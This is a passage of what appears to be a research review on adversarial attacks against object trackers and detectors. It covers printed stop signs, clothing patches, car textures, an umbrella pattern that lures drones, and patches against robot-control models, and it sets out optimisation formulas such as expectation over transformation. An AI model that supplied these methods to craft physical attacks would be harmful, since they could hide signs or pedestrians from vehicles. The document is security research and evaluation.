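The dashes for ROMTrack and MixFormer mean that SPARK and RTAA can't be applied to them, not that these trackers resist attacks. SPARK and RTAA need a list of candidate boxes with class scores, which the two trackers don't produce. Other attacks use different outputs. The same group's *TrackPGD* (2024) computes its gradients from the predicted mask, the outline of the target, and can attack MixFormerM, a version of MixFormer with mask output. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (2024) uses the predicted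 bounding boxes and includes examples in which its attack misleads TransT-M.

Nokabadi and colleagues also conclude that transformers with stronger cross-attention between template and search region are more robust. The evidence is mixed. Under the IoU Attack on GOT-10k, MixFormer lost less performance than TransT, but ROMTrack, which they describe as having heavier modelling than MixFormer, lost more than MixFormer. On UAV123, a set of aerial videos, the same attack reduced ROMTrack's success score by only 6.1%. They limited the attack's last stage to ten steps on UAV123, so the dataset may not explain the whole difference from GOT-10k.

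Raising the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ from 2.55 to 40.8 barely changed SPARK's results on UAV123. In the study's pseudocode, the limit applies to what each frame adds and not to the accumulated sum, so a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee a faint perturbation. Even at the lowest setting, some attacked regions in one video had a structural similarity below 50%.

Some transformer trackers designed for drones, such as AVTrack, save computation by using small gating modules to decide which transformer blocks to skip in each frame. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, attacked these trackers by training a generator to reverse the gates' decisions. The main loss is the average of $\eta_k l_k$, where $l_k$ is a gate's output before it is converted to a probability, and $\eta_k$ is +1 for a block that runs on the clean frame and −1 for one that doesn't.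 Minimising it turns active blocks off and inactive ones on. Other losses disrupt the features and the tracker's response map.

On DTB70, a set of drone videos, the attack cut AVTrack's precision from 84.3% to 16.1%. Without the gate loss, the attack cut precision only to 52.7%, so targeting the gates helped. LGTrack, which has fewer gated blocks, retained 47.7%. Liang and colleagues argue that a gate is inherently unstable because an arbitrarily small change can reverse a decision exactly at its threshold, but this argument doesn't show how often real frames lie near the threshold. RTAA cut AVTrack's precision to 19.0% without targeting the gates, so an attack doesn't need to target them to be effective.

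### One perturbation or a new one for every frame

At 30 frames per second, an attacker who needs a new perturbation for every frame has 33 milliseconds to compute each one. The table shows which attacks reuse earlier computation. Speeds given in frames per second include the time to run the tracker. The tracker is AVTrack in each case, and it runs at 79.5 frames per second without an attack.

| Attack | When the attacker computes a perturbation | Reported cost |
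|---|---|---|
| IoU Attack | every frame, through repeated queries | up to hours per video |
| Memory corruption, query flooding | each attacked frame | about 3 seconds per frame |
| RTAA | every frame, starting from the last one | 4.6 frames per second |
| SPARK | every frame, building on earlier ones | 62 ms per frame |
| CSA on the search region | every frame, with a trained generator | 17.0 frames per second |
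| Gate reversal | every frame, with a trained generator | 62.5 frames per second |
| CSA on the template | once, at the start of the video | no new computation in later frames |
| Universal perturbation | once, before the video | no new computation during the video |

Gate reversal is the only attack that computes a perturbation for every frame and meets the 30-frame limit, but it requires training on the victim tracker beforehand. The measurements come from different computers and implementations. Liang and colleagues list a universal perturbation at 11.4 frames per second, although adding a stored pattern should take almost no time. The speeds they report may therefore partly reflect how they implemented each attack.

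Guo and colleagues point out that reusing a universal perturbation across videos can be ineffective in single-object tracking because the target changes from one video to the next. One such perturbation still reduced AVTrack's precision on DTB70 to 48.2%, though the drop was only about half as large as the strongest frame-by-frame attacks caused. An attacker who perturbs the template avoids the time limit in later frames, but must have access to the image stream at the moment the user selects the target.

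## Do the attacks survive printing, cameras and motion?

Printed attacks can fool detectors in photographs and in video from a moving car, but the patterns that work are usually large and easy to see. In 2017, researchers still disagreed about whether any printed pattern could fool a detector from many distances and angles. Much of the newer evidence comes from simulators or from patches pasted digitally into existing images, and these tests leave out some of the difficulties of printing and photography.

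### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that an adversarial stop sign would fool an automated car only from a small range of distances. They took 180 photographs of stop signs, cropped the first 100 to the sign and computed three attacks on YOLO for each crop. They printed the attacked images on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Real signs are much larger than A4, so these distances correspond to a few metres on a road. The perturbations were far stronger than usual, with an $\varepsilon$ of 51 on the 0–255 scale for FGSM. The table shows how often YOLO detected a stop sign.

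| Version of the sign | Digital image | Print at 0.5 m | Print at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11% | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 0% | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated gradient steps, as in PGD | 0% | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack | 3% | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of them lowered it by more than one percentage point. But the result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because YOLO missed most of the unchanged signs too. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack was partly directed at outputs unrelated to the stop sign, which may have weakened it.

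For a road test, Lu and colleagues attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the perturbed prints. In one run it detected a sports ball, but only in two frames. The researchers argued that a majority vote over recent frames would correct such errors. A vote works only if the attack fails from most positions, and they left open whether someone could design a pattern that succeeds from most positions.

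### Why faint perturbations rarely survive capture

A faint perturbation usually consists of fine detail, which a camera loses as it moves away. Suppose a sign is 210 pixels wide in the image and an attack makes each pixel 8 steps lighter or darker. At three times the distance, the sign is 70 pixels wide, and each pixel averages nine of the earlier ones. If the changes have random signs, their typical size falls from 8 steps to 2.7. In a checkerboard pattern, it falls below 1. Such averaging probably explains why resizing weakened AFOG. A block of colour 30 pixels wide, by contrast, shrinks to 10 pixels but keeps its full strength away from the edges.

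A smaller test by Lu and colleagues, with 30 signs, fits this explanation. They computed the attacks on a traffic-sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns. The FGSM version lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, so distance doesn't weaken every pattern. In the physical tests, attacks with smaller values of $\varepsilon$ were even less effective.

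A full-image perturbation also depends on position, because it changes each pixel to suit its place in the image, and a moving camera shifts the scene relative to the perturbation. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of their perturbations, almost all of the effect disappeared.

A physical attacker also can't change the road or the sky, so the pattern has to fit on one object. If a sign covers 1% of the image, the attacker can change only 1% of the pixels. Those pixels usually affect the sign's detection more than the background does, but the attacker still has to change them much more than a full-image attack would. Most physical attacks therefore use bold, visible patterns on a sign, a patch or a whole vehicle.

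### Expectation over transformation

In the same month as the sceptical paper, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to make a pattern that works from many views. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), includes the changes of view in the optimisation. For an original image or texture $x$, it looks for an altered version $x'$ that solves

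$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, \lVert \text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2 \Big].$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a chosen distribution $T$. It can rotate, scale or darken a flat image, or render a textured 3D object from a random angle. $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the network's probability for the attacker's target class. The second term penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match human perception. In each round, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, averages their gradients and updates the pattern.

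Consider three patterns on a stop sign, with the detector's confidence in the sign at three distances:

| Pattern | Near | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

An attack computed only for the near view could produce sign A. Averaging over all three views rules out A but ranks C slightly above B, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still detect C from far away. Expectation over transformation (EOT) improves the average result but doesn't guarantee success from every view.

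Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier. They 3D-printed a turtle textured to be classified as a rifle and a baseball textured to be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier gave the target label in 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball photographs, and the correct label in 2% and 10%, respectively.

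These results disproved the idea that a change of angle always defeats an attack, but they didn't fully answer the objection about distance. For the printed objects, the farthest simulated camera position was only 20% farther than the nearest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. An attack designed to survive a wider range of transformations also generally requires a larger perturbation.

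Printing changes colours too. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in commercial 3D prints, so their transformations shifted each colour channel by up to 0.15 on a 0–1 scale, almost five times the common budget of 8/255. An alternative is to restrict the pattern to colours that the printer can reproduce. Attacks on detectors often combine EOT with a penalty for this and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

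$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(t(p))\big] + \beta L_{\text{smooth}}(p) + \gamma L_{\text{print}}(p).$$

The pattern is $p$, the attack loss falls as the detector does worse, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the penalties. Common forms of the two penalties are

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j})^2+(p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j})^2}, \qquad L_{\text{print}} = \sum_{i,j}\min_{c \in C}\lVert p_{i,j}-c\rVert.$$

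The smoothness term, or total variation, is small when neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Minimising it favours larger blocks of colour, which a camera can still resolve from a distance. The printability term measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours the printer can produce.

### Stop signs that fooled detectors

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* repeated the sceptical view in October 2017. By December, three of the four original sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had built attacks that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The attacks in their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), also worked with physical objects, though they needed large perturbations.

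At the end of that month, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, described stickers that hid a real stop sign from YOLO in almost every frame of a video. The stickers also worked on Faster R-CNN, but less well. Both detectors found the sign only when the camera was about a metre away. They gave no success rates, but reported that fooling detectors required simulating a wider range of conditions than fooling classifiers, partly because the pattern has to work wherever the sign appears in the image.

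Chen, Cornelius and colleagues published more detailed measurements in *ShapeShifter* (2018). They applied EOT to a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, using random backgrounds, positions, rotations and sizes. The attack averages its loss over all the region proposals that cover the sign, since there can be several. The step where the detector prunes proposals has no usable gradient, so in each round the attack runs the proposal stage first and then treats the surviving proposals as fixed. Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

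They made a strong and a faint version of each sign and photographed the prints indoors from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60°. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. "Any error" means that "stop sign" was not the detector's most confident answer.

| Intended error | Strong: intended class | Strong: any error | Faint: intended class | Faint: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
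| Person | 87% | 93% | 13% | 13% |
| Sports ball | 40% | 93% | 27% | 53% |
| Any wrong answer | – | 73% | – | 53% |

The faint signs did much worse, as we would expect if cameras lose subtle patterns. All the strong signs failed at 60°, and the optimisation had not simulated the distortion at that angle. The success rates also count some images in which the detector still reported a stop sign but with lower confidence, as it did in 3 of the 15 photographs of the "person" sign.

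Chen and colleagues then filmed the strong signs in a car park from a car approaching at 8 to 24 km/h, starting about 60 metres away.

| Intended error | Frames | Stop sign detected | Other object detected | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong answer | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector found an ordinary stop sign next to the printed one in every frame. A majority vote would not have helped, and a tracker that requires six consecutive detections would never have started a track for the altered sign. However, the ordinary sign was purchased, not printed from an unaltered image. In the earlier road test by Lu and colleagues, YOLO detected even unaltered prints later than a real sign, because they were smaller, blurrier and less reflective. Printing may therefore explain some of the missed detections at long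 range, but it can't easily explain why the detector reported a person in 190 frames.

The signs transferred unevenly to seven other detectors. The "person" sign hid the stop sign from three of them in at least 11 of the 15 indoor photographs, but the other four found it in 11 or more. The sign without a target class transferred least, and all seven detectors found it in at least 12 photographs.

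### Patches that hide people

A person can also carry or wear a printed patch. Liu and colleagues credit Thys and colleagues (2019) with an early success, in which printed patches hid people from YOLO. They also note that a flat patch often fails when the viewing angle changes or the surface bends. Later groups have therefore printed patterns across whole garments, or simulated folds in the cloth during optimisation.

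For a comparison in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach of Thys and colleagues to newer detectors that combine a visible and an infrared image. On LLVIP, a dataset of pedestrians in low light, the patches hid 14% to 20% of the targets, depending on the detector, compared with 4% to 7% for random patches. Software inserted the patches into the images and estimated how they would look in infrared, so these rates don't show how well the original printed patches worked in front of an ordinary camera.

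### Newer detectors in simulation and in photographs

Physical tests are hard to compare because the light and camera position change between photographs. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the CARLA driving simulator to address this. The benchmark covers 48 detectors, including DETR and DINO, and 23 physical attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs, including ShapeShifter. It renders the same scene with a clean object, with random noise on the object, and with each adversarial pattern, keeping the weather, sun and camera fixed. The noise version helps separate an attack's effect from that of any unusual surface.

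The benchmark measures success as $1 - M_{\text{attack}}/M_{\text{clean}}$, where $M$ can be mAP or average recall. If recall falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the success rate is 75%. Lian and colleagues ran more than 8,000 evaluations, which would be impractical with printed objects. But the simulator applies each pattern directly to a virtual surface, so the results don't reflect printer colour errors or real lens and sensor flaws.

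Liu and colleagues optimised their car texture in the CARLA simulator for distances from 5 to 40 metres, several camera heights and four kinds of lighting. They then printed it on matte film and covered a 1:18 model car with it. For both the simulator and the model car, the table shows the share of images in which the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Simulator | Model car |
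|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other transformer-based detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The attack lost about ten percentage points when moved from the simulator to the model car, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The loss was about the same for transformer-based and convolutional detectors. But a toy-sized car is easier to cover and photograph than a real one. The definition of success is also generous, because a car detected with a confidence of 0.45 counts as hidden, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would still report it. Chen and colleagues had used a stricter threshold of 0.3 for ShapeShifter.

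APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real, full-sized scenes. Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* to compare YOLO11, a convolutional detector, with RT-DETR, a fast detector of the DETR family. The dataset is older than both detectors, so its patches can affect them only by transfer.

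| Detector | Accuracy scores | Robust detections | Misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.15 and 0.12 | 1,052 | 123 |
| RT-DETR-50 | 0.17 and 0.13 | 1,417 | 406 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the transformer, RT-DETR, is better at preserving detections and that the convolutional network, YOLO11, is more resistant to misclassification. RT-DETR also produced more detections overall, which gave it more chances for misclassification. Even so, if the detection and misclassification counts don't overlap, misclassifications made up 22% of its total and only 10% of YOLO11's. Both detectors also make mistakes in ordinary photographs, so photographs of the same scenes without patches would be needed to tell how many of these errors the patches caused.

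### How well do patches transfer?

In the physical tests, transfer ranged from poor for most of the ShapeShifter signs to strong for the car texture that Liu and colleagues optimised on four surrogate models. Two recent digital studies report high success rates across architectures, but those rates overstate how well a single printed patch would transfer.

*Vision Transformers* (September 2025) adapts a patch attack from convolutional detectors, using EOT and simulated creases. The attack made four vision transformer classifiers, which separate images of people from other images, miss between 40% and nearly 100% of the people. The model that missed 40% was pre-trained on a larger image collection than its counterpart, which missed 66%.

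The paper describes this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. However, it lists a separate number of training steps for each transformer, which suggests that each one received its own patch. If so, only the method had to transfer. The paper includes one image in which a patch made for one transformer fooled another, lowering the probability of "person" from 99% to 30%. The patches were also large, at 30–60% of the image size.

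Zhu and colleagues studied how attacks transfer between three visible-infrared detectors: YOLOv8, COMO and C2Former, which uses a transformer to combine the two images. Their attack, CamoShift, adds a camouflaged patch and moves the object slightly in the infrared image, so that the two images no longer match. The attack counts as successful only if the detector finds nothing at either position. The table shows the success rates on DroneVehicle, a set of aerial images.

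| Surrogate | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 88.9% | 90.6% | 59.3% |
| C2Former | 82.8% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| COMO | 78.4% | 87.0% | 64.2% |

The damage depended more on which detector was attacked than on which one was used to compute the attack. COMO resisted best in every row, and even attacks computed on COMO did more damage to the other two detectors than to COMO.

A printed patch could not reproduce the whole attack, because it can't move an object in the infrared image. Zhu and colleagues moved the object with image-editing software to represent the mismatch that arises when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. An attacker would not normally control that mismatch. Adding the shift raised the success rate on COMO from 44.2% to 60.2%. CDUPatch, an earlier attack in the same comparison, leaves the object in place, so it is a better guide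 to what patches alone can do. Its patch, computed on COMO and pasted into the images by software, transferred to other detectors with almost no loss. It hid 54.5% of the targets from COMO, 51.6% from YOLOv8 and 56.6% from C2Former, compared with 3–5% for random patches.

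## What has been shown on whole robots and vehicles?

Researchers have used a printed umbrella to draw commercial drones towards the person holding it, and printed patterns to keep a production car from recognising a stop sign. They have also found that most of the published attacks they tried on production cars had no effect. An mAP score doesn't show whether an attack will change what a machine does, because it doesn't measure when the detector fails or for how long. To change the machine's behaviour, the failures must happen at moments that affect its next movement and last until it stops relying on earlier frames.

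### Stopping distance

A car at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², it travels 7 metres before the brakes act and 14 metres while braking, or 21 metres in all. An attack that hides a stop sign only beyond 25 metres causes no violation, because the car still finds the sign with 4 metres to spare. A tracker that waits for six consecutive detections at 30 frames per second uses up 2.8 of those metres, and the car still stops in time.

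We can compare two attacks in a test that covers all distances from 50 metres to 0 evenly, assuming that the car brakes only when it must.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances at which the sign is hidden | 25–50 m | 10–30 m |
| Average success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Car that forgets a lost sign after 0.3 s | stops in time | crosses the line |
| Car that remembers a sign until it has passed it | stops in time | stops in time |

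Attack B has the lower score but is the only one that causes a violation. The car with the shorter memory stops detecting the sign at 30 metres, drops it from memory at about 26 and passes the 21-metre mark without braking. When it detects the sign again at 10 metres, it is too late to stop. Attack A would also cause a violation if the car could brake at only 3.5 m/s², because it would then need 35 metres to stop.

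### The iCub humanoid

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) published an early study of attacks on a robot's vision, *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* They targeted object recognition in the iCub, a humanoid research robot that learns new objects from a human teacher. The study did not test an object detector, since the attack applied only after the robot's software had found the object and cropped the image around it. A pre-trained convolutional network turned the crop into 4,096 features, and a separate classifier used them to choose among up to 28 known objects.

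The attack lowered the score of the true class relative to its strongest rival, and recognition accuracy fell as the L2 limit on the perturbation rose. Small changes were enough because the attack's perturbations moved the network's features much further than random ones did. At an L2 length of 10, the average shift was 2.386 for the attack's perturbations and 0.022 for random ones. In one example, Melis and colleagues altered only the label of a detergent bottle, to imitate a sticker.

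All these tests used recorded images from the iCubWorld28 dataset. Melis and colleagues didn't make a physical object or have the robot reach for anything. The experiments showed a weakness in one part of a robot's vision but didn't measure how it would affect the robot's actions.

### Filmed signs and simulated driving

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often missed detections lead to missed stops. They combined video of real printed signs with a driving simulator:

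1. They printed five adversarial stop signs at full size. The signs came from three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and targeted YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.
2. They filmed each sign along a road at distances from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often the detector found it in each of nine distance ranges.
3. In the SVL driving simulator, they randomly deleted the car's stop-sign detections to match these rates.
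4. They passed the remaining detections to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering.

The simulated car approached the stop sign ten times each at 40, 48 and 56 km/h. None of the attacks made it cross the stop line, although the strongest had a 71.2% success rate against the detector. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames under the SIB attack, so the tracker was following the sign in time for the car to brake.

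The figure of 71.2% also overstates that attack's effect, because it comes from YOLOv2, which never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the nine ranges in the same way, YOLOv2's miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then changed how the patterns are computed. Earlier attacks sampled sign sizes evenly from a wide range, but a car at constant speed sees a small, distant sign for most of its approach. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. With $\eta$ frames per second and a speed of $v$, the number of frames per pixel of sign width is

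$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}.$$

A width of 40 pixels therefore occurs four times as often as a width of 80. The new method, SysAdv, samples sizes from this distribution. It leaves out distances at which the car is too close to stop or too far away for the detector to find the sign. The table compares the original attacks with SysAdv.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Success at the detector | Stop-sign violations |
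|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 40 km/h | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40 km/h | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 48 km/h | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 48 km/h | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 56 km/h | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 100% |

The attack success rate against the detector rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the violation rate rose by 40 to 100 points. When Wang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to FTE, its violation rate on YOLOv5 at 40 km/h rose from 0 to 10% of runs.

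The original finding of no violations also depended on hard braking. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, the unmodified FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs at 56 km/h with one tracker setting and 50% with another. With gentler braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop from that speed instead of 20, and at 36 metres the attack hid the sign in nearly every frame.

Pedestrians were also at greater risk than the stop-sign result suggests. Wang and colleagues used software to insert an adversarial T-shirt pattern into filmed images. In its original form, the pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. With SysAdv, the average rose to 82%. They report no collision rate for a pedestrian without the pattern, so the attack may not have caused every collision, particularly with YOLOv2, which has a short detection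 range.

The simulation drops each detection independently, so it may underestimate attacks that cause enough consecutive misses for the tracker to lose the sign. It may also make attacks look more effective than they would be in practice, because the attacker knew each detector's parameters and the simulated car had no second sensor to check the camera.

### Production cars

Attacks on a production car have to work without knowledge of its vision model or software. In an early success reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

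Most of the group behind the stop-sign simulations later tested how widely such attacks succeed. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They recreated RP2, SIB and FTE, computed each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, and put the printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Only one car recognised both kinds of sign, which left five pairings of car and sign, or 30 combinations across the three attacks and two detectors. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park, approaching the sign at 8 km/h from about 50 metres away.

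In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car, the attack hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models in the original papers.

These hardware tests measured what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it braked. Three runs are also a small sample, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of cases. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than any single combination. The low speed probably also helped the cars recognise the sign. Over 50 metres, the camera had about 22 seconds to do so at 8 km/h, but would have had only about three at 56 km/h.

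Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous, because it counts all sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that all models of a brand behave the same way.

The researchers suggest that memory may explain many of the failures. In a separate test, they showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary trackers keep a lost object in memory for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

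However, memory can't explain which car the attacks fooled. The only car they fooled had this memory, and the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign. The fooled car's detector must have missed the altered sign whenever a detection would have entered the memory. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models could explain why the attacks failed on the other cars as well as memory does.

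Memory also makes false signs more dangerous than hidden ones, because a false sign has to fool the car only once, while a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. Suppose there are five such moments, and each attack has an independent 80% chance of success at each one. The chance that the real sign stays hidden throughout is $0.8^5$, or 33%, while the chance that the car accepts the false sign at least once is $1 - 0.2^5$, or 99.97%.

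Wang and colleagues built this effect into a new measure and applied it to video of printed stop signs, so this part of the study is an analysis of recorded data. When the attacker knew the detector, the RP2 attack's success rate at hiding the sign was 56.8% under the old measure and 6.6% under the new one. On six models that the attacker didn't know, including DETR, the SIB attack hid a sign in 12.4% of cases but made a false sign appear in 64.2%.

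*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a small physical test in which a pedestrian wore a patch on A4 paper on the chest. As a car approached, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the collision. With blank paper, it detected the person with a confidence above 0.9. The car covered those 4 metres at less than 2 m/s, or walking pace. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example, it could have stopped within 1.3 metres if the detector had found the pedestrian. The two-second gap is long enough for a track to be deleted under the 60-frame rule that Jia and colleagues used, but the test measured the detector's output, not a braking decision.

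### Drones that follow a person

A drone that follows a person often controls its distance by the size of the tracked box. If the box shrinks, the drone takes this to mean that the person is moving away, and flies closer. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this rule with a pattern printed on an umbrella. The pattern makes the tracker lock on to a small part of the umbrella with high confidence. If the drone starts at distance $d_0$, it stops at

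$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0,$$

where $r$ is the width of the false box relative to the umbrella and $\lambda$ is the width of the umbrella relative to the person. If umbrella and person are equally wide and the false box is half as wide, a drone following at 12 metres moves in to 6.

To pull the drone even closer, the pattern must keep shrinking the tracker's box as the umbrella fills more of the image. Xie and colleagues simulated the drone's approach in steps and optimised the pattern over all of them. This produced a nested pattern in which the tracker selects smaller and smaller parts.

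The first tests used umbrellas against open trackers on a custom-built drone. For safety, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella until the tracker's bounding box returned to its original size, so the tests used a real camera and tracker but the drone did not fly. From starting distances of 6 to 12 metres, the nested patterns brought the drone within half a metre of the umbrella in every run, against both MixFormer and a SiamRPN tracker. Patterns made without the stepwise optimisation never brought it that close. The study also reports success rates of 100% for coming within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs started closer than that.

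Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what software the drones ran. A dash means the drone was already within the distance at the start.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

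The researchers also captured the DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after drawing it closer. During one attack, the drone's controller showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella as the drone descended and flew forward. These flights are the most direct evidence in this report that a printed pattern can change how a finished product behaves.

Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern came from MixFormer, a transformer tracker, without the stepwise optimisation. The pattern looks like a small standing person, so an ordinary picture of a person might have worked too. In digital tests on MixFormer, a photograph of the target on the umbrella scored 46.3% and this type of pattern scored 42.0%. The main results for the commercial drones don't include such a photograph or a plain umbrella, so they show that the drones are vulnerable but not how much the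 adversarial optimisation contributed.

### Robot arms and mobile robots

Many recent attacks on robot arms target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models don't output bounding boxes as object detectors do, so the results show how printed patches can affect a robot, but not how an attack on an object detector would.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested patches on a physical robot whose model the attacker didn't know. The robot attempted three tasks three times each, covering grasping, placing and manipulating objects. It failed in every attacked run, wherever the patch was placed. The paper still describes physical transfer as harder than transfer in simulation, partly because smoothing the arm's path and mechanical redundancy can compensate for some wrong decisions.

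*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) attacked five robot-control models in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. A patch placed next to an object disrupted the robot's handling of that object, and moving the patch to another object shifted the disruption to that one. Two printed patches also disrupted a real robot, although the success rates are reported only in the supplement. A failed grasp is a system-level effect, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. To judge the danger, experimenters would also need to record the arm's path, speed, and force.

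Evidence is scarcer for robots that drive or walk through buildings. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes research on adversarial attacks against navigating agents as relatively limited. Adversarial Overlay, one of the few detector attacks with a robotics test in the overview by Li and colleagues, used the Gazebo simulator. A warehouse robot moves more slowly than a car and can stop in a shorter distance, but it works closer to people, so neither the stop-sign results nor the drone flights predict how it would respond.

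### Do memory, planning and other sensors absorb attacks?

The stop-sign simulations and the car tests support the view that the rest of the system compensates for many attacks on the detector. A tracker bridges short gaps in detection, the system remembers a sign it has already detected even if the detector later misses it, and the planner needs only one timely track to stop the car. If this view is right, a high success rate against the detector is weak evidence of danger, and many published attacks would have no effect on the road.

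The same experiments also support a more worrying interpretation. SysAdv raised the violation rate from zero to up to 100% by choosing distances better, with no more access to the detector than the original attacks had. Gentle braking was enough to make an older attack succeed. The memory that protects a car when an attack hides a sign can also make it retain a false sign. The drones set their distance directly from the size of the bounding box, so little in the system could reduce the effect of an error in that size.

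A second sensor may help, depending on how the machine combines the two. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss a pedestrian in 90% of frames, while a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, misses them in 5%. If the misses are independent and the car reacts when either sensor detects a person, it misses the person in 4.5% of frames. If it reacts only when both detect one, it misses the person in 90.5%. The second rule protects better against false objects, so a designer has to weigh unnecessary braking against missed pedestrians. LiDAR is also less useful for signs, because it normally can't capture the number on a speed limit sign.

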